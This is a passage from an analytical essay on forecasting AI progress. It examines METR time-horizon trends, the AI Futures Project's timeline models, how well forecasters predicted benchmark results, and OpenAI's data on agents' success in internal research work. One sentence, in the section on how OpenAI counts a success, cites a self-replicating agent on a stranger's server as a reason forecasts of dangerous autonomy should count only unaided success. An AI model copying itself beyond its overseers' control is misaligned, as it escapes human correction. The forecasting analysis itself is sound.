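This never exceeds 36 months, however large n becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite after three years. The table compares the waits in months under this assumption and others, all starting from 40 hours.

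| Length of each doubling compared with the last | To one month | To one year | To three years | To an unlimited horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 8 | 26 | 36 | never |
| The same | 7 | 20 | 26 | never |
| 10% shorter | 7 | 16 | 19 | 36 |
| 20% shorter | 7 | 13 | 14 | 18 |

The shape of the curve hardly affects the forecast date for a one-month threshold, because so few doublings remain. For a three-year threshold, the forecast is 14 months or 36, depending on the shape. When each doubling takes 20 per cent less time than the last, tripling the threshold from one year to three adds only about six weeks to the forecast.

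The forecast then no longer depends on picking exactly the right threshold, but it also depends much less on what agents can do today. If the current horizon were four hours instead of 40, a steady trend would reach a one-year horizon 12 months later, while the trend with 20 per cent shrinkage would reach it less than three months later. Almost all of the forecast therefore comes from the assumed shrinkage, which the data barely constrain. The horizon doubled 5.3 times in about 18 months, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025 to Astra's 40 in September 2026. That fits a steady doubling time of 3.4 months, but it fits equally well with a doubling time that fell from 4.3 months to 2.7, since the horizons of individual models are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

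In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. These figures could reflect either growth that keeps speeding up or a single increase in the growth rate when developers began to train models heavily with reinforcement learning.

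If the acceleration was a single step, growth may slow again. At first, developers spent little computing power on reinforcement learning compared with the rest of training, so they could increase it tenfold at modest cost. Once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of training, another tenfold increase requires nearly ten times as much total computing power, which takes years and enormous sums of money. On this argument, doubling times should gradually return towards seven months during 2026 or 2027.

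Greenblatt's experience is a reason to be cautious about strong predictions, in either direction, about the effect of reinforcement learning. He had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Progress that year was somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps, even though several developers had greatly scaled up their training.

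The slowdown hasn't appeared yet. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is close to the one it measured in January 2026, and in its review of Anthropic it saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times during the review. Even if growth returned to seven-month doublings after one more fast doubling, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a month of work in about 11 months instead of seven. The delay would be much longer if the dangerous level were a horizon of years.

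### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research leads rapidly to superhuman AI. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing; the scenario was never their joint forecast. Lifland also says that such a detailed story was bound to be less likely to come true than a vague one, and that they accepted this in order to offer specific hypotheses.

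The group later built the AI Futures Model, a quantitative model based on effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. The original version uses METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires and when developers will have that much. The model also simulates how automation then speeds up research.

This setup combines both disputes described above. A higher horizon threshold raises the effective compute that an automated coder needs, while faster-than-exponential growth lowers it. The second factor makes a large difference in Kokotajlo's numbers. Opus 4.6's 80 per cent horizon was about an hour, so one working year was 10.9 doublings away. At 4 to 4.5 months per doubling, a steady trend from the model's release in February 2026 would have reached that length between September 2029 and March 2030. But AI Futures Project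 gave Kokotajlo's median in April as mid-2028. The difference of well over a year must come from assumptions about accelerating growth, which are much harder to test than the trend.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that the horizon method has "huge weaknesses". They don't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They also note that people disagree strongly about how far the horizon's growth will outpace an exponential, and that different answers lead to vastly different predictions.

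In August 2026 they therefore added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. In its simplest form, this method works just like the horizon formula:

wait = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

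Here u is the present uplift, U is the uplift that an automated coder would provide, and d is the doubling time of (uplift − 1). Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for d. On these estimates, (uplift − 1) must grow from 1 to 19, which requires log₂ 19, or 4.2, doublings. That would take 21 months, until May 2028.

The threshold is less of a problem here than with horizons. The full model sets it at an uplift of 32 in the median case, and using 32 instead of 20 delays the forecast by less than four months. The present uplift is harder to determine. In a study published in February, METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but believed this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April, employees gave estimates with a geometric mean of 4. With the other two inputs unchanged, a present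 uplift of 1.04 puts the automated coder in spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 puts it in September 2027. The method therefore moves much of the uncertainty from the threshold to the present uplift, which researchers can measure better with more work.

The doubling time also comes partly from surveys. Anthropic employees' estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it to five months out of respect for other researchers' judgement. They argue that even if employees exaggerate, the doubling time is unaffected as long as the exaggeration doesn't grow. That is correct, but the exaggeration may have grown, because employees who have watched their company's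 products improve dramatically may have become more enthusiastic about them.

The table gives the authors' overall August forecasts for the automated coder. All the forecasts assume that companies move as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
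| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts have medians that span more than two years, although they all use the same model and evidence. Their long tails reflect the chance that the trend leaves out something important. The forecasts are nearly the same at the early end, which matters most for planning.

The methods based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave quite similar dates, which the authors called "somewhat encouraging". This is some evidence against a gross error in any one of them. But each method estimates the same quantity, the effective compute needed for an automated coder, and the estimate then goes into the same model. If that model is wrong about how compute grows, or about how automation feeds back into research, all three dates will be wrong.

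### The revision of November 2026

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, in August, their group had judged that reality was moving 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. The biggest reason for the new conclusion was METR's review of Anthropic, which reported a twofold acceleration, about 80 per cent of it due to AI. From these figures they derived a 1.7-times speed-up from AI, which matches 2^0.8.

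The forecast is for a superhuman AI researcher, a more advanced milestone than the automated coder. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50 per cent chance before 2029. He and his co-authors now all think it will probably happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

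They reached this view by comparing several methods, most of which extend a trend without modelling any further acceleration from automation. They use "research taste" to mean skill at choosing and designing research. They also refer to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organization Epoch AI computes for each model from many benchmarks.

| Method | Arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
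|---|---|
| Linear extension of growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential extension of self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extension of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extension of research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Toy model by Tom Davidson, if improvements in software alone can sustain an explosion in capabilities | some time in 2027 |
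| AI Futures Model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

None of these methods needs a threshold in hours. They measure AI's effect on research more directly, which avoids translating performance on METR's tasks into research ability. But several rely on figures about a single company, either from METR's review or from Anthropic's staff, so the six methods are less independent than they look in a table.

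The February 2027 date deserves particular caution. Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its parameter ranges unchanged, and selected the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. Even the most aggressive of the August distributions, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November, so the new median comes from a small minority of the model's runs. Selecting runs is sound if the model is right, but such a surprising observation is also a reason to suspect that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

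Additional evidence makes the predicted date later. In many of the selected runs, AI's contribution rises faster than it apparently did in reality. When the selection also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the remaining runs grew more slowly and predicted later dates.

The 1.7 figure is uncertain. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration throughout that range, its contribution could be from 1.2 to 2.4 times. The low end matches the value for May, so AI's contribution might not have grown in six months. Outsiders can't narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of such scenarios who said the review "is missing too much".

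Other readers accept the direction of the revision but think it goes too far. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown. He also argues that people who changed their minds because of METR's review should have done so months earlier, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed about their internal pace. This criticism has merit, since the group had access to much of that material for its August update and left its forecasts nearly unchanged.

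The condition about deliberate slowdowns now matters in practice, because both OpenAI and Anthropic held back work in the second half of 2026. At the current pace, though, Anthropic's six-week delay on new models amounts to less than half a doubling of the time horizon. Only a pause of several months by more than one company would shift a forecast as much as choosing a three-year threshold instead of a one-year threshold.

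## Statistical and expert forecasts checked against outcomes

Most of the evidence about how well anyone predicts AI progress comes from forecasts of test results, which can often be checked within a year. It is too early to check a forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. Some forecasts of test results come from statistical models fitted to past results, and others come from people who consider the trends along with whatever else they know.

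### Predicting agents from general benchmarks

The usual statistical tool is a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's errors to the computing power used to train it. Researchers fit it to a family of models that share a training recipe but differ in size. A law fitted to one family predicts another poorly, because some recipes produce more capable models with the same computing power. Few researchers can afford to train their own family.

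Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training any models. They collected the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on general benchmarks, which test things like factual knowledge, school mathematics and writing short programs. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. A single weighted average of the scores, the first principal component or PC-1, therefore accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation between models, and three such components accounted for about 97 per cent. In simplified form, with one component, the method rests on two equations:

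S = θ log C + ν

P = σ(βS + α)

Here S is a model's general capability, C is its training compute, and P is its predicted success rate on some harder task. θ and ν differ between model families, but β and α are the same for all families. σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The predicted success rate is 5 per cent when βS + α is −3, 50 per cent when it is 0, and 95 per cent when it is 3. Steady growth in general capability can therefore look like a sudden jump on a particular task.

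Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 weaker models and predicted the results of the 30 stronger ones. Their predictions were good on four tasks that other researchers had called "emergent" because success seemed to appear abruptly. This held even when the weaker models did little better than chance. They published their curves in May 2024, and the curves for these tasks also accurately predicted the results of models released between then and September.

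For agents, the study held out the best-performing tenth of models on each of two benchmarks of varied agent tasks. These were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other. The predictions were accurate even though the held-out models scored more than 10 per cent above the rest. Programming ability had a large weight in the predictions. This is encouraging, but the test covered only two models, and both benchmarks report an average over many tasks, which can hide a missing skill.

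The method also can't provide a date by itself, because it needs a new model's benchmark scores or the efficiency of its model family, and neither is available for a model that doesn't exist yet.

### From a release date to an agent's score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods, each of which starts from either training compute or release date. Two predict a benchmark score directly. The other four first predict a measure of general capability with a straight line, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. That measure is either PC-1 or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a platform where users choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

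To backtest the methods, the researchers sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points, counting only models that were the best yet at release.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
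|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date with PC-1 did best in the backtest. For the real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose the runner-up, release date with Elo, because nearly every leading model has an Elo rating but many lack the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires. The backtest supports that choice only weakly. Some test periods were as short as two months, whereas the forecasts reached almost a year ahead, and the six benchmarks used mostly consist of questions to answer, not tasks for an agent.

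The forecasts covered three benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 real software problems from GitHub, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench is METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, on which the starting code scores 0 and a strong human expert's solution scores 1.

Pimpale and colleagues made low and high forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified and Cybench. The low forecasts assumed their own simple scaffold, and the high ones assumed the best publicly reported scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of SWE-Bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62 per cent in the best public one.

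### The results at the end of 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the scores that models had reached by the end of 2025 and the median predictions of 421 people who took an AI Digest survey. Most respondents were early in an AI career, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, low | Pimpale and colleagues, high | Survey median | Result |
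|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | – | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | – | – | 40% | 40.7% |

The statistical method and the survey both forecast scores that were six or seven points too high on SWE-Bench Verified and 16 to 20 points too low on Cybench. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5 per cent, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

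The two groups' Cybench forecasts were too low for different reasons. Pimpale and colleagues noted at the time that few people had put much effort into elicitation on the benchmark, so their high forecast was extrapolated from low-effort results. Some survey respondents thought the tasks were very hard. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because such scores might bring more scrutiny.

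The forecast for RE-Bench was the least accurate. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the expert solutions around December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents did so about a year before the central date. This was within the interval, but an interval of nearly eight years is a weak test of the forecast. The high forecasts for reaching a 90 per cent score were March 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified (interval October 2025 to September 2027) and December 2026 on Cybench (April 2026 to April 2029). All the intervals extend much further after the central date than before it, so the method treated long delays as more likely than equally early arrivals.

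Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative. They had fitted the forecasts almost entirely to models that improved through larger training runs, and developers were just beginning to train models to reason at length before answering.

### Flaws in the benchmarks

The outcomes are less certain than the table suggests. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and the highest attainable score varies from 1.25 to 2.53 between tasks. Depending on which two are missing, the average maximum for the other five could be from 1.54 to 2.03. Epoch AI adds that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. The Cybench result is also incomplete, with Claude Opus 4.5 solving 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic reimplemented from the original 40.

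A more serious problem with SWE-Bench Verified is that some of its tests reject correct solutions. Epoch AI initially doubted that faulty questions explained why scores had stopped near 81 per cent, since earlier analyses put the error rate at 5 to 10 per cent and models had collectively solved 87 per cent of the problems. The Decoder later reported that OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 problems or 16 per cent of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score 84 per cent, and no model could have legitimately reached the forecasts of 87 and 88 per cent.

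The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. It isn't clear which effect was larger in 2025, so the overestimate on SWE-Bench Verified is poor evidence that forecasters expected too much of the models' programming ability.

### Inferring time horizons from a general index

Forecasters now use a similar two-step method for time horizons. METR's tests take a lot of work and don't cover every model, whereas Epoch AI's general index, the ECI, is available for many more. A forecaster takes the models that have both an ECI score and a measured horizon, h, and fits a line:

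log₂ h = a + b × ECI

The forecaster then enters the ECI score of an unmeasured model, or the expected score of a future one, into the formula. The formula uses a logarithm because ECI rises by a roughly constant number of points per year, while horizons grow exponentially. The result depends heavily on b, the number of times the horizon doubles per ECI point.

A time horizon estimated from an ECI score depends on the assumed conversion between the two, as Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show. In January 2026, Cotra (2026) predicted that by the end of the year the best ECI score would rise from 154 to 169 and the longest 50 per cent horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours. These forecasts imply that the horizon doubles with every 6.5 ECI points. In March she raised her horizon forecast to more than 100 hours. If her ECI forecast stayed the same, each doubling would now take less than 3.5 points.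 A model ten points above the last measured one would have a horizon about three times as long under the January conversion and more than seven times as long under the March one.

Data for choosing between such conversions exist only within the range of measured models, but forecasters most need an answer outside it. METR's estimates are also least precise at the top of that range, so the strongest models do little to determine the slope. The composition of ECI also changes as Epoch AI adds new benchmarks and agents saturate the old ones, so a ten-point gain in 2027 may come from quite different abilities than one in 2024.

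The inferred horizon also applies only to the kind of task in METR's suite. Naam argues that extrapolations from ECI greatly overstate the length of the real research tasks that AI can complete. Even a perfect fit between ECI and METR's horizons wouldn't resolve this objection, because both come from tests with clear right answers.

### Human forecasts of the 2026 horizon

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them how long the best 80 per cent time horizon would be at the end of the year. The longest measured when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from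 the public.

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year could then be correct only if the best horizon grew by less than 10 per cent in the remaining seven and a half months. The institute published no interval for the year-end figure, so we can't tell how surprised the panel should have been.

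The medians look like an extension of METR's original trend, which had a doubling time of about seven months. That is the rate needed to grow from 1.5 hours in late April to 3.4 hours at the end of December. At the 131-day doubling time METR published in January, 1.5 hours would grow to 5.8 hours by the end of the year.

The panel was also cautious about later progress. The median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would reach an 80 per cent horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from 3 hours 6 minutes, which would take until early 2027 even at seven months per doubling.

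Cotra's forecast of January 2026 also used the old doubling time. Her median for the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In March Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December.

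She traced her error to a rule of thumb of two doublings a year. Starting from five hours in January, the possible doubling times led to very different year-end forecasts:

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra had rounded the forecast from the slowest trend up to 20 hours, then raised it to 24 in case recent growth was faster. She concluded that she should have predicted the next year from growth over the previous year rather than the previous seven. She had also extrapolated from January, although Opus 4.5 came out in late November, so every extrapolation left out more than a month of growth.

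Her new guess of over 100 hours is roughly what results from extending the 2025 trend from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February. She also saw a reason horizons might soon grow even faster, which is that a month-long project is usually a collection of shorter tasks. An agent that could reliably do 80 hours of work might therefore manage much longer projects by splitting them up and keeping good records. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, partly because dividing a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months.

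Cotra may have raised her forecast too much in March. Faisal reported a working week for the best models in November. If that means a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours, the result is at Cotra's 80th percentile from January and less than half her March guess. A calibrated forecaster should see results at or above the 80th percentile one time in five. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks by then and the figure is for a model released in September, more than three months before the end of the year.

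Forecasts for other kinds of software work are far higher. For software tasks that are easy to check and require few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50 per cent horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but 90 per cent horizons of only hours or days. This could be right even if METR's figure for its own tasks is a working week, so a horizon forecast can be scored only if it specifies the tasks.

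### Do the errors run in one direction?

Most forecasts made in 2026 were too low, including the two horizon forecasts and researchers' estimates of how much AI was speeding up AI research. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. According to Infobae, METR found that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Some of that acceleration may have causes other than AI, and the low end of METR's overall range would still be consistent with Greenblatt's forecast.

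The survey's median forecasts for 2025 were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, too high on SWE-Bench Verified, and almost exactly right on the other two benchmarks. Cotra, who ranked third among the 421 respondents, overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that members of the project forecast Cybench well but overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified and RE-Bench. Greenblatt had also thought horizons might grow much faster in 2025 than they did.

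Survey respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue, an exception to the idea that enthusiasts overrate AI's practical usefulness. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey caused part of the error by giving a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was already out of date. But even tripling the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19 billion.

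The run of low forecasts in 2026 is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. Three unbiased forecasts with independent errors will all be too low one time in eight, but this rises to half the time if one unexpected event determines all three errors. The 2026 forecasts were far from independent. Cotra and, apparently, the median panellist relied on the same seven-month doubling time, and the horizons and the speed-up at Anthropic both reflect the same few models. The agreement between the survey and the statistical method in 2025 also suggests shared sources of error, since the direction of the error depended more on the benchmark than on who made the forecast.

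Forecasters do seem to make one systematic mistake, which is to give too much weight to old data when growth has recently changed. This would make forecasts too low after an acceleration and too high after a slowdown, so adding a fixed correction for past underestimates would make them worse after a slowdown. METR warns in its review of Anthropic that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it is.

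### From forecasting scores to forecasting danger

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked professional forecasters when models would reach given scores on the company's dangerous-capability tests. These scores bear more directly on dangerous autonomy than scores on SWE-Bench Verified do. But someone still has to judge which score would mean that an agent could replicate itself in the real world. Forecasters can't practise that judgement as they can practise predicting scores, because they almost never find out clearly whether it was right.

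OpenAI's risk levels provide a partial check on the 2025 survey, which asked whether the company would raise them in four areas of its original framework. The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance for cybersecurity, 65 per cent for model autonomy, and 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three levels. If those probabilities had been right and the events independent, the chance of this would have been about 12 per cent. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so the median forecast of 40 per cent cannot be scored. The answers depended on OpenAI's decisions and definitions as well as on what its models could do. Some respondents took that into account and expected OpenAI to understate the risks.

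A controlled trial in biology led to the opposite error. It studied people using AI rather than autonomous agents, but it measured practical help directly. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others could also use language models from mid-2025.

Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result.

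| Forecasters | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only about nine people succeeded in total, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from AI, but it does rule out anything close to the 27 per cent that the median forecaster expected. The same models had been improving quickly on benchmarks, and OpenAI had raised its biological risk level during the year. A developer may reasonably raise the level before anyone has demonstrated real-world harm, so correctly predicting that decision is not the same as predicting harm.

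Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or causes $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3 per cent, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. The people who had predicted the trial best gave a median of 0.18 per cent, so accuracy made little difference. After learning the trial's result, 65 forecasters answered again. Thirty of them left their estimates unchanged, and the overall median fell only to 0.2 per cent. A year without such an outbreak would do little to show which forecasters were right.

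Researchers disagree in the same way about automated AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, which METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute because people who accepted the same measurements still disagreed about their implications.

Cotra's revision shows that forecasts of time horizons and forecasts of automation can be only loosely connected. In January she gave a 10 per cent chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. Other forecasters told her that this seemed high. In March she raised her horizon forecast more than fourfold but kept the probability at about 10 per cent, because she still thought AI systems lacked research judgement and creativity.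 Redwood Research, which used a later deadline of 2028, nearly doubled its probability of full automation, from around 15 per cent to just under 30.

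## What agents do in real work

AI companies now give agents much of their research work, and the companies' records show how agents do on tasks that weren't designed as tests. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated how often coding agents succeeded on tasks that the company's researchers had given them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded on their own 23 per cent of the time in March and 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

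These rates are far below what METR's tests suggest. OpenAI's agents complete about a third of tasks that take four to eight hours. The best models should complete roughly three quarters of them if they have a 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours and their success falls with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.6's did.

### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI first released figures of this kind in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). For that report it used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts work sessions by outcome. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could determine, and dropped any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Task lengths were estimates of how long a person would need. OpenAI updated its method for November, according to Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, so the September and November figures don't form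 a single series.

Leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes probably raises the success rate, because tasks with clear outcomes resemble the checkable problems developers train their models on, and agents are likely to do worse on the rest. A classifier can also misclassify bad work as good. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents' apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

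The amount of human help matters too. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A simple count of interventions doesn't distinguish a trivial correction from the idea that made the task possible. Success with help is fine for a company that wants useful assistants, but a forecast of dangerous autonomy should count only success without help, because an agent that has copied itself to a stranger's server has no researcher to correct it.

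OpenAI also announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. The announcement is compatible with a 35 per cent success rate on tasks of less than a day, because the definition allows for human direction and doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. A system can therefore qualify even if it fails most half-day tasks when working alone.

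### Easy and hard kinds of work

The rates differ very widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. The table combines the rates in OpenAI's report with others that TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, took from it. Some rows are broad categories and others are single types of task, so they may overlap.

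| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

Agents did worst at several kinds of software work, even though developers have trained them most heavily on coding. One likely reason is that software work has to meet a stricter standard. Code has to work with a large existing system, whereas many different summaries of an experiment would satisfy the person who asked for one. The percentages therefore don't rank the kinds of work on a common scale of difficulty.

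The time a task takes a person is a poor guide to its difficulty here as well. Watching a training run can take four hours because the run lasts that long, and most of that time requires little skill. Four hours of work on the code that serves a model to millions of users is much more demanding.

The low rates matter more than the high ones for forecasting fully automated research. A company needs training environments to produce a new generation of models, so people will still have essential work to do if an agent only monitors and explains.

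### What researchers choose to delegate

OpenAI warned that part of the rise in agents' success rate since March may come from changes in the tasks that researchers delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) notes. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and serving-code tasks, and agents' success rates stay at 79 per cent for monitoring and 25 per cent for serving code. If monitoring grows from 20 to 40 per cent of delegated tasks, the overall success rate rises from 36 to 47 per cent, although the agents haven't improved.

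Something like this may have happened. OpenAI's September report found that agents' output grew notably between January and August in technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work at the top of the table.

But researchers also respond to better agents by giving them harder work, which lowers the success rate. OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. A researcher who kept difficult three-hour problems for herself in March may have handed them to agents by October. The recorded success rate then understates the agents' progress, because the tasks in the two-to-four-hour band have become harder.

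The growth in use makes it difficult to tell whether the agents' improvement or the change in tasks had the larger effect. Between May and October, agents' working time rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. Many of the October tasks must therefore be ones that nobody would have given to an agent in the spring, or that nobody would have done at all. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving each new model the same sample of old requests.

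### Google and Anthropic

Google published a chart much like OpenAI's when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, but the chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. According to Naam, agents at Google succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about nine minutes long.

Google also assessed how far AI had automated its own machine learning research. Its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found that AI was automating some components of the work, with people still involved, but found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. This is possible because a faster component doesn't speed up the whole if researchers then wait for something else. The blogger thezvi, in a piece also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, warns that such "holistic" assessments, in which a company runs various tests and then makes an overall judgement, work only if the company has a strong safety culture.

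Anthropic measures how much of its work its model Claude "led", meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, that share was 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, according to Infobae. None of the tasks that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people. OpenAI's 46 per cent is the share of attempts that succeed, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which company has the better agents.

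### Minutes at work, hours on benchmarks

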